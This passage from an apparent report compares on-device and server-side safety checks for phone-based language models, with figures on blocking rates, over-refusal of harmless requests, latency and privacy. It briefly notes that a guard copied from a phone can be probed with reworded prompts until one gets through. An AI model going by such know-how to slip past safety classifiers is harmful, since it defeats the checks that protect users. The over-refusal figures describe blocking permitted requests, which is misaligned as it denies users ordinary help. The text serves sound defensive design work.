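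HARISSA might catch the bleach advice, because that answer is wrong even though it doesn't look harmful. But it predicts only whether an answer is right, so it has no basis for flagging accurate instructions for making a poison. A guard such as Llama Guard has the opposite strengths, and a phone would benefit from both. It is also unclear how well HARISSA would work outside exams, because Alkiek and colleagues cite evidence that such probes transfer poorly from one set of questions to another.

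The more reliable check also has to wait until the answer is complete. On the medical questions, given one right answer and one wrong one, the probe on finished answers would rate the right one higher 83% of the time, compared with 63% for the probe used before the model starts writing. In the earlier example, the app would have to hide the text for 10 seconds or show it and risk having to retract it. Showing it would still be asynchronous review, but the verdict would come at 10 seconds instead of 11.5, with no upload.

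### What a reviewer misses when it sees only the answer

A check on the phone can use everything the local model used, including the user's documents, without uploading any of it. When Zhou and colleagues withheld the retrieved evidence from SAFESHIELD's release decision, accuracy dropped, as described earlier, mainly because the system blocked too many answers. It blocked 11 of 200 answers with the evidence and 68 without it. The answers it released were about equally faithful to the documents in both cases.

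A remote reviewer that saw only the response might make the same kind of mistake by withdrawing many good answers because it couldn't confirm them. If someone asked the phone to summarise a tenancy agreement, the reviewer would need the agreement to check the summary, and uploading the agreement would reveal far more than uploading the summary alone.

Zhou and colleagues also ran an experiment that resembles a review finishing too late. SAFESHIELD recorded its decisions to reject requests but continued as if it had accepted them. The share of harmful requests it stopped fell from 81.5% to 54.0%, so 55 more of the 200 requests got through. Retracting an answer late is better than never enforcing the rejection, but for a short answer the result may be almost the same.

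Rejecting a request early also saves time. On 400 harmful requests, the full system gave unsafe answers to 0.25% and took an average of 0.3 seconds. Without the check on the request, it gave unsafe answers to 6.75% and took 4.0 seconds, because it wrote and checked answers to many requests that the full system would have rejected first.

In a test with 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests, SAFESHIELD blocked 88.0% of the harmful ones, compared with 69.0% for its language model alone. But it allowed only 89.5% of the harmless ones, compared with 98.5% for the model alone. Refusing one in ten harmless requests would quickly annoy users, so doubtful cases flagged by a strict local check need a second review before they are blocked.

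### What each side can do that the other can't

A provider can update a server's reviewer for everyone within minutes, while a new 440-megabyte guard reaches each phone only when the phone downloads it. Dahshan, Mamun and Debnath note in *SWARM-LLM* (2026) that local models can drift from the cloud model as the provider updates it. Someone can also copy a guard from a phone and try as many wordings as they like until one gets through. A server can limit attempts and keep its reviewer secret.

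A server can also find patterns across accounts that a guard on one phone can't detect. If an update makes the local model recommend mixing bleach and vinegar to 200 people in one afternoon, each phone holds only one of those answers, but the server can detect the wider problem. It could also detect when several accounts each ask for one part of the same forbidden instructions.

A check on the device works offline, so switching to flight mode doesn't disable it. If it is fast enough, it can stop an answer before anyone reads it. It also keeps conversations private, which is why Nakka and colleagues argue that relying on server models for safety "defeats the purpose of On-Device AI". Their argument is fair for people who chose a local model for privacy, but less so for those who mainly wanted quick answers.

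### Sending only uncertain cases to the server

A sensible way to combine on-device and server checks is to have the phone handle the clear cases and send the rest to the server. The phone first filters the request, then checks the answer and either shows it, withholds it or uploads the exchange for review.

Suppose the local check withholds 60 of the 100 harmful answers in the earlier example, along with 100 harmless ones. It gives uncertain results for another 30 harmful exchanges and 5% of the harmless ones, and passes everything else. As before, the server catches 90% of the harmful exchanges it receives and flags 1% of the harmless ones.

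| Per 100,000 exchanges | Server reviews every answer after display | Local check, then server review of uncertain cases |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges uploaded | 100,000 | 5,025 |
| Harmful answers stopped by the phone | none | 60 |
| Harmful answers caught by the server | 90 | 27 |
| Harmful answers missed | 10 | 13 |
| Harmless answers blocked or retracted | 999 | about 150 |

The combination misses three more harmful answers but uploads 95% fewer exchanges, and it stops most of the harmful answers before anyone sees them. As in the earlier trigger example, the false-alarm figure is probably too low, and the total could reach about 1,100.

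The phone passes ten of the 13 missed answers with high confidence, so the server never receives them. They may include the most convincing mistakes, such as the bleach advice. The provider would still need random checks to find them.

The developer also has to decide whether the app shows uncertain answers while the server reviews them. In the earlier example, holding back text in blocks delayed each answer by 3.5 seconds, or 97 hours over 100,000 exchanges. Holding back only the uncertain answers would reduce the total to about 5 hours. Because that delay is so small, the app should probably hold uncertain answers by default and use asynchronous review when the likely harm is slow and correctable or the network is unusually slow.

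However, the saving depends on a fast local check. A filter that takes 135 milliseconds adds less than 4 hours in total. With Meta's compact guard on the 2024 phone, every answer could take 4.5 seconds to appear, or 125 hours in total, which is worse than having the server check everything.

The closest published system, SWARM-LLM by Dahshan and colleagues, chooses where to answer a question instead of reviewing the answer afterwards. It uses small models on local machines, and sends a question to a cloud model if a classifier flags it as risky or the local models seem too uncertain. In a test on a desktop computer, it sent 28% of 50 prompts to the cloud. It took 5.1 seconds on average, compared with 4.5 for the cloud alone, because it often tried the local models first and then contacted the cloud anyway. The test didn't measure whether its answers were safe.

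Its results also show a privacy problem with sending only uncertain cases. SWARM-LLM uploaded 72% fewer prompts than a cloud-only system, but it still uploaded eight of the ten that concerned safety. On a phone, questions about self-harm, drugs or abuse, which people most want to keep private, would be much more likely to reach the server than questions about recipes. The provider should therefore explain this to users before they agree to the review, and use servers that erase the exchange.

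When the cloud is unavailable, SWARM-LLM refuses risky questions or gives a safe local response, but still tries to answer questions that are merely difficult. On a phone, a local check would improve the offline default described earlier, because the app would have to withhold or label only the doubtful answers. For a question about a medicine dose, the app could suggest the package leaflet instead.
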